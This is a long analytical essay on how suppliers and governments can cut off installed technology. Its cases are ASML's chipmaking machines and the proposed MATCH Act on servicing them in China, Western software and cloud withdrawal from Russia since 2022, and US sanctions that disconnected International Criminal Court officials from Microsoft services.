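In April 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's senior managers whether an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML, which says it has never shipped one there, then circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports the contents of the document, which Bloomberg had seen. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that it had decommissioned, none of them in China. It wrote that it could automatically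 detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in the fleet, and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

ASML thus receives telemetry from its EUV machines. This makes the reported shut-off more plausible, because the connection that carries data to Veldhoven could also carry a command, but the document does not show that ASML can stop a machine. ASML also cannot track every machine this way. If a machine goes offline, ASML knows that it has lost contact but may not know where the machine is going. Decommissioned machines presumably send nothing, so ASML must rely on paperwork or inspections to know where those 26 are.

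The American officials were not convinced. Several told Bloomberg that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special transport equipment. They provided no documents and did not say they had proof of a working EUV machine there. ASML denied the exports.

### The F-35: no switch, but plenty of dependence

Even if ASML firmly denied that it could disable its machines remotely, customers would learn little about what would happen without its help. European governments had this problem with the F-35, the American fighter jet that many of them fly or have ordered. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, European politicians and journalists asked whether Washington could disable its allies' jets. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgian and Swiss defence officials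 also said that nobody could block the aircraft remotely.

These denials were about a remote lock, but the operators still depend on American spare parts, software updates and mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. A country that lost all this could still fly its jets the next morning, but over the following months fewer of them would be fit to fly and their radar data would go out of date. Portugal's defence minister cited doubts about American reliability that month when he was asked about buying the F-35. Israel is less exposed than most operators because it negotiated the right to maintain its jets at home and add its own electronics, though it still needs American parts.

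### The MATCH Act

The US Congress may soon make it possible to withdraw support for ASML's machines throughout China, something no government has yet done to any country. The machines at issue are from the generation before EUV and use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The better ones, called immersion machines, put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Chipmakers can print still finer patterns by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, though this method, called multi-patterning, is slow and wasteful. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used it to make seven-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and now makes Huawei's AI chips this way.

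The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and it has required licences for the best DUV machines since 2023. Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on new sales doesn't affect those machines, so American officials turned to maintenance. By April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that China had bought before the controls (Fortune, 2024), but ASML continued to service them.

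The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the US government the final say over sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, and over both sales and servicing at certain Chinese factories. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists the five companies whose factories the act would automatically cover: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC.

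The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, defines servicing very broadly. The definition includes remote work, repairs, diagnosis, training, software updates and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". Under this definition, an ASML engineer who explained over the phone how to adjust a machine would be servicing it.

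Under the bill, American diplomats would first ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. If those countries missed a deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies by claiming authority over foreign products with any American content. ASML's machines have substantial American content because their light sources come from Cymer, a company in California.

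The versions of the bill differ in how much time they give the allies and in how strictly they treat servicing.

| Version | Time for allies to act | Servicing at the listed factories |
|---|---|---|
| House bill as introduced, April 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it |
| House committee's text, April 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence required, with no explicit policy of refusal |
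| Senate bill, April 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it |
| Compromise for the defence bill, December 2026 | Text not yet published | US permission required, no outright ban |

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate's terms, and Eastland reported the compromise. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leading lawmaker to agree to put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill. As of 5 December, Congress had not yet voted on the package.

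Even under the compromise, a government can stop maintenance by refusing licences or taking months to decide. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* tells investors that the compromise's value depends on which customers and servicing jobs get permission, and how quickly. The committee's text is ambiguous about the standard for granting permission. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) has no policy of refusing servicing licences, but it requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could refer to the preceding paragraph, which sets a presumption of denial for exports.

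If the bill passes, the US government will hold a kill switch for machines that the Dutch company ASML built and Chinese companies own, because it could stop ASML's engineers from servicing them.

### How fast would the machines degrade?

ASML's machines are usually expected to deteriorate within about a year without its maintenance, but there is little evidence for that figure. It appears in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article by Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The article argues that ending maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's fleet of immersion machines "in just a year". It cites one unnamed expert, who said that the machines need maintenance by ASML about every six months. A machine would therefore miss about two visits in a year, but the article does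 not estimate how many more faulty chips the machine would produce.

The American Enterprise Institute's paper also gives an interval of about six months, without estimating how quickly output would fall. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+, gives a range of 12 to 18 months before yields suffer, but doesn't attribute the estimate to anyone.

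None of these figures comes from measuring machines that had gone without service. Both think tanks also want the United States to restrict maintenance, so they have some reason to expect quick results. ASML and its Chinese customers know far more about how the machines age but have no incentive to publish what they know.

The closest thing to a real test came in October 2022, when new US rules led American toolmakers such as Lam Research and KLA to withdraw their engineers from YMTC, which had relied on them to run and expand its factory. YMTC had a difficult year but kept making chips. The test was only partial because many suppliers from other countries stayed, and YMTC could buy some replacements from Chinese toolmakers. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a chip factory will stop production within months of losing some of its support.

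The speed would also depend on what the Chinese engineers can do themselves. They could take parts from some machines to repair others, and hire people whom ASML had trained. Nie and her co-authors see an advantage for the United States here, since China has few high-end lithography engineers, and those who keep old machines running can't develop new ones. A year seems plausible for a noticeable loss of quality in the most demanding work, where multi-patterning leaves little room for error. For simpler chips, the machines would probably last longer. (A product without mirrors to clean or stages to align, such as an AI chip, may take longer again.)

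### What a ban would cost ASML

AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* credits Bank of America with an estimate that a ban on both servicing and sales of immersion machines could reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. IO+ reported in November that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, had warned of the same reductions from a full ban on servicing, but it probably got both the source of the figures and the scope of the ban wrong.

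The revenue figures support AllMind. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gave the usual estimate of the service revenue at stake as $1 billion to $1.5 billion. That is about 3 to 4% of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, so a ban on servicing alone could not cost the company 14%. Most of the loss would come from machines it could no longer sell. The same article puts total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

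JPMorgan's analysts expect ASML's revenue to be 10% lower than projected, and its earnings per share about 12% lower, if the bill becomes law. In their worst case, ASML loses up to half its revenue from servicing existing immersion machines (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*).

ASML does not seem to have published its own estimate of the MATCH Act's financial effect. When the Biden administration was pressing for limits on maintenance in 2024, the outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, said they would not significantly affect the company's finances from 2025 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. But he was talking about a few Chinese factories, while the MATCH Act covers every plant of the five listed companies. A supplier that earns only a few per cent of its revenue from servicing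 a customer might give up that work under pressure with little resistance. ASML stands to lose much more, since the bill would also restrict sales.

### The Dutch government's objection

The Dutch government already forbids or licenses many of the exports in question, and it objects above all to Washington making the decision. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Four days later, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*.

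The concession on servicing did not change the Dutch position. Sjoerdsma said on 4 December that he wanted Congress to withdraw the whole bill. If it passed, he said, the Netherlands would have to find a way to prevent its implementation, according to 观察者网's *荷兰罕见硬气* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a letter to Congress the same day. Reporters asked him whether he would use ASML's machines, which American chipmakers also need, to put pressure on Washington. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reported that he wouldn't say but ruled nothing out. Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

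A remote lock takes effect before anyone can object to it, but the Dutch have had eight months to lobby against the bill since its introduction, and would have several more before any controls applied to ASML. Chinese chipmakers have had the same time to prepare. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. The stockpile would protect them less against a ban on maintenance than against a ban on sales, because the extra machines will need servicing too. Beijing has also adopted rules this year under which it could punish companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

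### Would a ban push China to copy the machines?

Critics of the bill, including Dassen in October, have argued that it would speed up the development of Chinese replacements. ASML wants to keep its Chinese customers, but people with less at stake agree with him. A lithography veteran who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. Graphein said the company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

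While ASML's engineers visit regularly, a factory that dismantles a machine loses equipment it needs for production and risks losing their help. If the visits stop, a machine that is wearing out anyway may be worth more as a model to copy. There has apparently been at least one attempt already. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeats a story from the magazine The National Interest, whose sources said that Chinese engineers damaged a DUV machine while trying to copy it and then had to ask ASML for support. If the story is true, access to a machine is not enough to copy it. The story also suggests that servicing helps those who try, because ASML repairs what they break.

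Supporters of the ban reply that China is already trying as hard as it can to become independent in chipmaking. Nie and her co-authors point out that Beijing has pursued this for more than a decade, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. They conclude that new restrictions won't change its goal. That is probably right about the government but less convincing about the chipmakers, which must decide every year whether to buy a proven Dutch machine or an unproven Chinese one. Analysts at Bernstein, a broker, estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Export controls tightened throughout that period, so they may well have contributed, although subsidies and better Chinese tools would also have raised the share.

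The effect of a ban on servicing would depend on whether China could replace its existing machines before they wore out. UBS expects Chinese companies to produce immersion DUV machines in large numbers within two to five years, but no viable EUV machine within a decade, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. If the think tanks are right that output would suffer after about a year, a complete ban might hold back Chinese chipmaking for one to four years. The effect would be smaller if the machines lasted longer or the ban sped up their replacement. Once China had replaced them, the United States would lose most of its leverage, because Chinese factories would no longer need ASML's engineers. The threat of a ban would remain effective for much longer with EUV machines, but those are in the factories of TSMC and other companies that Washington wants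 to keep running.

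## Withdrawal of software and cloud services from Russia after 2022

If Congress passes the MATCH Act, Chinese chipmakers may have to run their Dutch machines without help from Dutch engineers. We have more evidence about how Russian companies cope, because they have had to manage without many of their Western software suppliers since 2022. The withdrawal was slow and patchy. Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in the second week of the invasion, but it only began to close companies' cloud accounts in May 2024, and copies of Windows already on Russian computers kept working.

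### From a halt in sales to a legal ban

On 4 March 2022, Microsoft announced that it would suspend all new sales of products and services in Russia. It added that it was stopping "many aspects" of its Russian business to comply with sanctions, which made the decision sound more legally required than it was. The Brussels think tank Bruegel explained in *The decoupling of Russia* (2022) that neither American nor EU sanctions explicitly covered software at the time. Most suppliers acted voluntarily, although financial sanctions also made it hard for Russian customers to pay them.

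That month, the American database company Oracle suspended all its operations in Russia. SAP, a German maker of business software, stopped new sales but kept servicing the software of existing customers, including the airline Aeroflot and the bank Sberbank. Microsoft also stopped only new sales. Oracle's customers seem to have fared worst. The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* quotes Nikolai Komlev, the head of a Russian computer industry association, as saying that Oracle had left abruptly "along with prepaid licenses". Distributors, integrators and end customers then went to court over the losses.

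Contracts help explain why the other two were more careful. Bruegel pointed out that a supplier can easily turn away new customers but may be sued if it stops serving existing ones. If a government orders it to stop, the supplier can often argue in its defence that the law has changed, so a supplier that wants to leave may welcome a ban.

A vendor can withdraw a cloud service by letting its contracts run out. *SAP and Cloudflare defend themselves after Ukraine accuses them over Russia activity* (Meyer, 2022) reported that SAP had decided not to renew its Russian cloud contracts and planned to end support for software on customers' own computers.

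Microsoft took longer to decide. *Russia* (Zinkin, 2023) cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that Microsoft had offered renewals to about a thousand unsanctioned Russian companies. But in August 2023 Microsoft notified Russian customers that it would renew nothing after 30 September. Microsoft said this was because it could no longer process payments to a local bank account, according to *Microsoft to freeze license extensions for Russian companies* (Antoniuk). Existing subscriptions would run to the end of their term.

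BM.GE's *Microsoft will stop extending licenses to Russian companies* (2023) reports that a Microsoft representative told Forbes the decision followed EU, American and British sanctions. That explanation is only partly convincing, because although the EU had banned IT consulting for Russian companies since October 2022, as the law firm DS Avocats notes, it had not yet banned ordinary business software. Microsoft may have had no lawful way to collect payment, or it may have decided that looking for one wasn't worth the effort.

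On 18 December 2023, the EU banned anyone subject to its law from supplying the Russian government or companies established in Russia with software for managing a business or for industrial design and manufacturing. The ban is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023). (News reports, including BleepingComputer's, often cite 2023/2873, a regulation of the same date that amends a different set of sanctions.) It covers programs for accounting, logistics and customer records, as well as computer-aided design programs for drawing parts. The European Commission's *Software* (2024) confirms that it also applies to downloads and updates. Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to wind up existing contracts, and Western-owned companies in Russia were exempt until 30 September 2024.

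Microsoft is an American company, but EU law applies to its business within the EU. In early March 2024, Microsoft wrote to Russian customers that the sanctions obliged it to end their subscriptions by 20 March. After that they would lose access to the products "or any data stored in them", according to the text of the letter published by BleepingComputer. Amazon sent its Russian cloud customers a similar letter.

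Microsoft then missed the deadline. Softline, a large Russian distributor of its products, discussed a postponement with Microsoft and expected it to wait until the end of March. TASS's *Microsoft not yet blocking its cloud products in Russia* (2024) reported on 1 April that Softline had still seen no blocking. Microsoft began the cut-off on the evening of 16 May. It disconnected companies in batches of five to ten, starting with the data analysis service Power BI, the diagram program Visio and the planning program Project, according to Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024). Neither Microsoft nor the EU seems to have explained publicly how the company could keep supplying these products for eight weeks after the deadline.

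The second round, in early September, affected Microsoft 365, Office 365 and the meeting service Teams, according to TASS's *Microsoft starts cutting Russia off from its cloud services*. This round may have gone further than the law required, because the EU's list of banned software doesn't mention email, word processing or video calls. But Microsoft often sells these together with business software, and its March letter had warned about "bundled services". Its lawyers may have found it safer to end a whole bundle than to argue about each part.

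Almost everything known about the two rounds comes from Softline. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) relied on it, as did the Russian agencies, and Microsoft did not answer BleepingComputer's questions. Softline sells Russian alternatives and help with switching to them, so it had a reason to alarm its customers. But it also said so when nothing had happened, and other Russian companies confirmed that they had received Microsoft's letter.

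The United States followed with two rules of its own that September. From 12 September, *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), issued by the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from providing anyone in Russia with IT support or cloud services for much the same types of software. Four days later a Commerce Department rule banned exports of such software, including updates to copies that Russian customers had already bought, as the law-firm blog Cleary Trade Watch explains. American suppliers were now legally required to withhold support that they had been free to continue in 2022.

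### What stopped and what kept working

When services were cut off in 2024, Softline's customers saw their subscriptions change to "disabled" in the administration console and lost access to the software and the files they kept with it. Russian companies stored around 30% of their corporate information on Google's office services in 2023, according to Antoniuk. Google reportedly began blocking those services for sanctioned companies in August 2023.

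Software on a customer's own computer was much harder to stop. DatacenterDynamics reported that the EU sanctions did not affect Windows or Office. Softline, however, expected Microsoft to block all versions of Excel and the keys for Office. Softline may have meant only subscriptions and new activations, because there is no known report of Office failing across Russia on computers where it was already running.

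| Microsoft product | Where it runs | What happened to Russian companies |
|---|---|---|
| Power BI, Visio and Project online | Microsoft's servers | Microsoft began disabling subscriptions in May 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 and Teams | Largely Microsoft's servers | Microsoft began disabling subscriptions in September 2024 |
| Azure, for renting computing power and storage | Microsoft's servers | On Softline's list for blocking; nobody seems to have published how many customers lost it |
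| SQL Server, a database | The customer's servers, in the installed version | Softline expected an end to security updates |
| Windows and Office, installed copies | The customer's computers | Kept working; Microsoft reopened updates after an interruption |

Microsoft reversed part of its withdrawal of support. Russians can again download Windows and Office updates without a VPN, according to Leave Russia, a project that tracks companies' exits. Microsoft doesn't seem to have given a reason. In 2022, Bruegel had warned that Russian civilians' computers would be easier to hack without security patches, and questioned whether that harm was proportionate.

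The same concern is probably part of why Microsoft left individuals' accounts alone in both rounds. Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites, had raised it publicly in 2022. It dropped customers linked to sanctions but kept serving ordinary Russians, many of whom used its app to get around state surveillance. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that leaving Russia completely would "do more harm than good".

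### Nvidia and the chips already in Russia

A Russian company with Nvidia chips was in much the same position as one with installed copies of Windows. It had the hardware in its own racks but depended on Nvidia for new drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a chip. It might also have needed licences for some of Nvidia's other software.

Nvidia stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022. According to Andreikovets, in *Technical giant Nvidia will close its office in Russia*, in July it stopped selling and renewing licences for its cloud gaming software, which companies use to stream games to players from their own GPUs. In September the US government banned supplies of the most powerful Nvidia and AMD chips to Russia and China. The ban did not cover chips that customers already had.

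At the end of September Nvidia told its Russian staff that it would close their office. It still had 240 employees there, mostly engineers, down from more than 300 before the invasion, and it offered them jobs in other countries. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Cease All Russia Operations as Ukraine War Rages On* (2022) reported that Nvidia had kept the office open until then to support employees and their families. The company said that it could "no longer operate effectively there", according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Confirms Complete Russia Withdrawal*. Nvidia itself chose to leave, and leaving was not expensive, since Russia accounted for only about 2% of its sales, a figure reported in Kholodnova's *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia*.

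The gaming licences are the only part of this known to have affected products that customers were already using. It is not clear whether the software stopped, slowed down or kept running without a licence when they expired.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia blocked existing Russian customers from getting drivers, or that it disabled any GPU in Russia. Russian officials would have had good reason to publicise a remote lock on Russian supercomputers, so their silence suggests that there was none. A block on drivers could more easily have gone unreported, because an engineer in Moscow who can't download a driver can get it from a colleague abroad. Old drivers also keep working, and cause trouble only when the owner wants to run newer software that they don't support.

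Intel's processors are in many Russian computers and servers. Sources told Tom's Hardware that Intel had at first blocked Russian users from downloading its software, but the downloads later became available again. In a response republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Intel said that its operations had not changed recently and that access to driver updates was "part of Intel's warranty obligations". If the sources are right, Intel restored support for existing customers at least partly because of those obligations.

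Customers who rent their chips have much less protection than those who own them. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced a ban on AI services for Russia. According to the law blog CM Trade Law, the ban has covered access to AI models, to platforms for training and running them, and to computing on GPUs since 25 November 2025. Under this rule, a Russian laboratory with its own Nvidia servers can go on using them, while one that rented the same servers from a European cloud company would have lost access on that date.

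### How Russian users adapted

Many Russian companies kept using Western software. In August 2023, nearly a year and a half after Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia, Forbes Russia estimated that up to 90% of Russian corporate customers still used Microsoft products. In November 2025, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, complained that large companies were holding on to their Western software and waiting for the situation to change, and that they had learned to update and adapt it themselves (reported by the Russian technology site CNews, 2025). Shadayev is hardly an independent source, but the admission was awkward for him because his ministry is in charge of replacing that software.

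Some Russian customers kept buying Western technology through other countries. Many Russian organisations had bought Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts before the 2024 cut-off, BleepingComputer reported. State agencies and large companies reportedly used intermediaries abroad. A year after the American network supplier Cisco left Russia, its equipment was still arriving through resellers in Asia and Turkey, although Cisco had destroyed $19 million worth of spare parts in Russia. EU law also lets a European supplier keep serving a multinational company that has Russian subsidiaries, unless the supplier has reason to suspect that the software is really for one of them.

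In March 2022 the Russian government was already considering whether to encourage users to ignore foreign copyright. Petr Gorodetsky of STREAM Consulting said in 2025 that many companies still used pirated software or copies imported without the maker's consent, often because this was cheaper than switching to a Russian product. HotNews.ro's *Rusia vrea să interzică firmelor să folosească software produs în străinătate* relays his remarks from The Moscow Times. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of pirated or unofficially imported copies, and the companies that use them have no reason to disclose it.

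The Russian state wants to replace foreign software with domestic products. In March 2022, President Putin banned purchases of foreign software for critical information infrastructure, meaning important computer systems in government and in sectors such as energy, banking and transport. These systems were to stop using foreign software by 1 January 2025. Three months before that date, an association founded by Rosatom, Gazprom Neft, Russian Railways and other large state-linked companies asked for individual deadlines, according to the Bulgarian site Money.bg. Interfax's *Критическую информационную инфраструктуру хотят перевести на российское ПО до 2028 года* reported that the ministry proposed in September 2025 to move the deadline to 2028. Two months later, Shadayev admitted that two years would not be enough for many products.

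On 18 November 2026 the Russian government published another timetable for moving critical systems to Russian software. Systems whose failure would do the most damage have until 1 September 2028, or until 2031 or 2036 in some cases where a state-approved project is still developing the software they need. Kommersant's *Для 92% объектов КИИ переход на российское ПО отложен до 2036 года* reports the official explanation that delays for these systems depend on such projects, and that a lack of software alone is not enough. All other critical systems, about 92% of the total, have until 2036, eleven years later than the deadline Putin first set.

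How well Russian software replaced Western software depended heavily on the industry. Realnoe Vremya's *How businesses are switching to domestic software* collected experiences in the Russian region of Tatarstan in 2025. A restaurant owner said that 90% of his industry there used domestic software, but he had been using it all along, so this isn't really evidence of adaptation. A clothing brand that had left the Canadian shop platform Shopify found that Russian services met its needs, partly because it no longer sold to Western countries. A hotel manager said she didn't know a single hotel that had given up the Western booking system OPERA for a Russian one. Switching would cost a hotel millions of roubles, and it would lose its guests' histories. Her company's three-star hotels did use Russian systems, but she would have moved them to OPERA that same day if it had cost less.

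In a factory, replacing unsupported software can be more disruptive than keeping it. A cybersecurity specialist cited by the Ukrainian news site Delo.ua said that installing a new control system may mean halting production. A Moscow research institute with close ties to the government put the cost of replacement to the Russian economy at 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024 (about $20 billion, or a little under 1% of GDP). Russian developers have warned that they will raise prices by 10 to 40% in 2026 because of higher taxes, which will discourage companies from giving up their pirated copies.

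### How far to trust the Russian figures

The digital ministry says that Russia has more than 33,000 domestic programs in its official register and more than 200 special projects under way. These figures are weak evidence that a power station can run on the programs. The association of Russian software developers estimates that 40 to 45% of critical infrastructure operators had switched to domestic software by the end of 2025, CNews reported in November 2026. The association's members sell the replacements, so it has reasons both to advertise progress and to ask for stricter rules.

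Other figures are lower. The Moscow Times reported that only five of Russia's 25 largest state companies had switched by the end of 2024. FTData, a Russian database supplier, said about 20% of its customers in critical infrastructure had begun a real migration by late 2026. These numbers measure different things, and none comes from an independent audit. FTData's technical director also put the financial sector's readiness at 100%, which is hard to take literally. In 2024, big banks had asked for a delay until 2027 because they had no comparable replacement for what SAP and Oracle supplied.

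The official percentages depend on which systems companies count as critical. Until now companies have largely decided this themselves, and many counted as few as possible to avoid the obligation. Shadayev said that at one point more than half of the significant systems on record, perhaps two thirds, were medical scanners in hospitals, while some large corporations had registered only a handful or none. The 92% with a deadline in 2036 may therefore include many scanners and omit much more important systems.

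The repeated postponements are better evidence of Russia's reliance on Western software than any of these percentages. The government had to move the deadline even though it has wanted its critical systems off Western software since 2022, can order state companies to comply, and has threatened slow companies with fines of up to 3% of their revenue.

### Did the withdrawal show strong leverage?

The slow replacement of Western products can be read as proof of strong leverage. More than four years after the first suppliers left, most operators probably still depend on these products, and those that replaced them have paid heavily. Companies that had moved to Western clouds were especially exposed. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told Haider and Modrich (2022) that going back to their own servers would be tough, because they would need data centres and staff at a very bad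 time to look for them.

But a company can depend on a product without depending much on its supplier. A Russian factory that runs a 2021 copy of a German program needs the program every day, but the supplier can do little except withhold the next version. Dinsdale also noted that the Russian government did not keep its systems on Western clouds, so a cloud cut-off would mostly hurt private companies. These companies had little influence over the war. There is no sign that the loss of software changed Russian policy. Once a supplier has closed an account, it can no longer use the threat of closing it. The EU's aim was more modest than changing policy. The Commission wrote that the software ban was meant to deprive Russian users of the latest developments and to hamper industry, and it may well have done so to some extent.

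Microsoft's customers got formal notice about seven weeks before renewals ended in 2023 and a few weeks at most before the cloud deadline in 2024. Microsoft's delay gave them at least as much useful time as its letter did. The withdrawal can be read as weak because customers had two years' warning and could use substitutes, but the two years are counted from the end of new sales, which existing customers could easily take as a sign that their own service was safe. Some did use the time well. The mobile operator Tele2 said in March 2024 that the cloud cut-off would not affect its clients because it had already replaced all its Microsoft products.

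Russian substitutes were also weaker than this reading requires. If they had been good enough, the government would not have needed to extend its deadline to 2036. Many companies instead kept using the same Western software without support, and sometimes without a licence. That explains why the damage was limited, but it is only possible with products that run on the user's own equipment and are easy to copy. Users cannot restore a closed Azure account this way, and they cannot copy GPUs as they copy software.

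If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had closed every Russian company's account in March 2022, many companies would have lost their data before they could copy it. The suppliers could have afforded to close the accounts. Daniel Ives of Wedbush Securities estimated that leaving Russia would cost cloud companies at most 1 to 2% of revenue. But John Freeman of CFRA Research warned that breaking contracts with companies that had no part in the war would be bad business, and that companies in other autocratic countries might rethink their ties to Western cloud providers if they saw it happen.

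## Orders that cut off customers in friendly countries

Freeman was thinking of customers in autocratic countries. But since 2025 an official at a court in The Hague, an Indian oil refiner and everyone who used Anthropic's two best AI models have also lost American services. In each case the supplier was willing to serve the customer until a government's sanctions or orders made it stop, or led it to believe it had to. Buyers can't avoid this kind of cut-off by choosing a friendly supplier, because even a friendly supplier must obey governments. None of the three cases involved disabling a chip.

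### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States has never been a member. A few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Trump signed an order on 6 February 2025 allowing sanctions on the court's staff, and the Treasury put the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. The official reason, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations*, is that any attempt by the court to prosecute Americans or certain citizens of allied countries threatens US national security and foreign policy.

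Anyone at an American company who supplied Khan with technology now risked a million-dollar fine and twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026). In May 2025, Quell reported for the Associated Press, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft had not answered her questions.

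Two weeks later Microsoft issued a denial. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft thus confirmed that Khan was disconnected, without naming who did it, and denied only that it had stopped serving the court as a whole. When a member of the British parliament asked what the case meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products, ministers cited the denial and declined to comment further (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

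Microsoft's other explanations are hard to reconcile. It told the New York Times that the decision to suspend the account had been made in consultation with the court (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays another version, in which the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the decision had been the ICC's and not Microsoft's (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). When one MP objected that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised and asked the committee to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction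 evidence*, though it apparently still maintains that the court controls its users' access.

Microsoft probably either disconnected Khan itself or made it clear to the court that he could not keep his account. The difference matters little to other customers. The sanctions bound Microsoft regardless of its views, and a court administrator in The Hague who closed the account to preserve service for everyone else would also have been obeying the US government.

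The court responded to the warning by backing up evidence, in case Microsoft had to stop working with it, and by paying salaries several months in advance. On 31 October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German interior ministry had founded. Office programs are easier to replace than the systems that hold the court's evidence. The prosecutor's office had spent years moving its evidence onto American cloud services, including RelativityOne, which it bought from a Chicago company under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. Herman von Hebel, who ran the court's administration from 2013, recalled that nobody had discussed the nationality of suppliers at the time. In early 2026 the court was still using Microsoft products, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

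### When Washington sanctioned the whole court, it left the email on

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC itself, after sanctioning 17 individuals and organisations. The sanctions alone would have cut the court off from American technology companies, and Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reported that they did, but the Treasury issued four general licences the same day. These are standing permissions for certain kinds of business. One of them, General License 14, allows internet services, business software, data storage, backup and related cloud services, and has no expiry date, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026). The permission for most other business, such as rent and salaries, expires on 7 April 2027.

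Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, sees General License 14 as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) quotes his conclusion that even if Washington sanctions a company in an allied country, "it may not turn off email and Slack". The article also reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had told American diplomats in July to push back against talk of a kill switch. If Harrell is right, the uproar over one man's mailbox helped to protect email for the whole institution. The Treasury can still withdraw the licence, which does not cover the judges and prosecutors whom Washington has sanctioned by name.

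Sanctions on individual judges have disrupted their everyday payments and online services. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost told NPR that she had lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada and had begun to lose access to services from Amazon and Google. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou can't order online if an American intermediary is involved.

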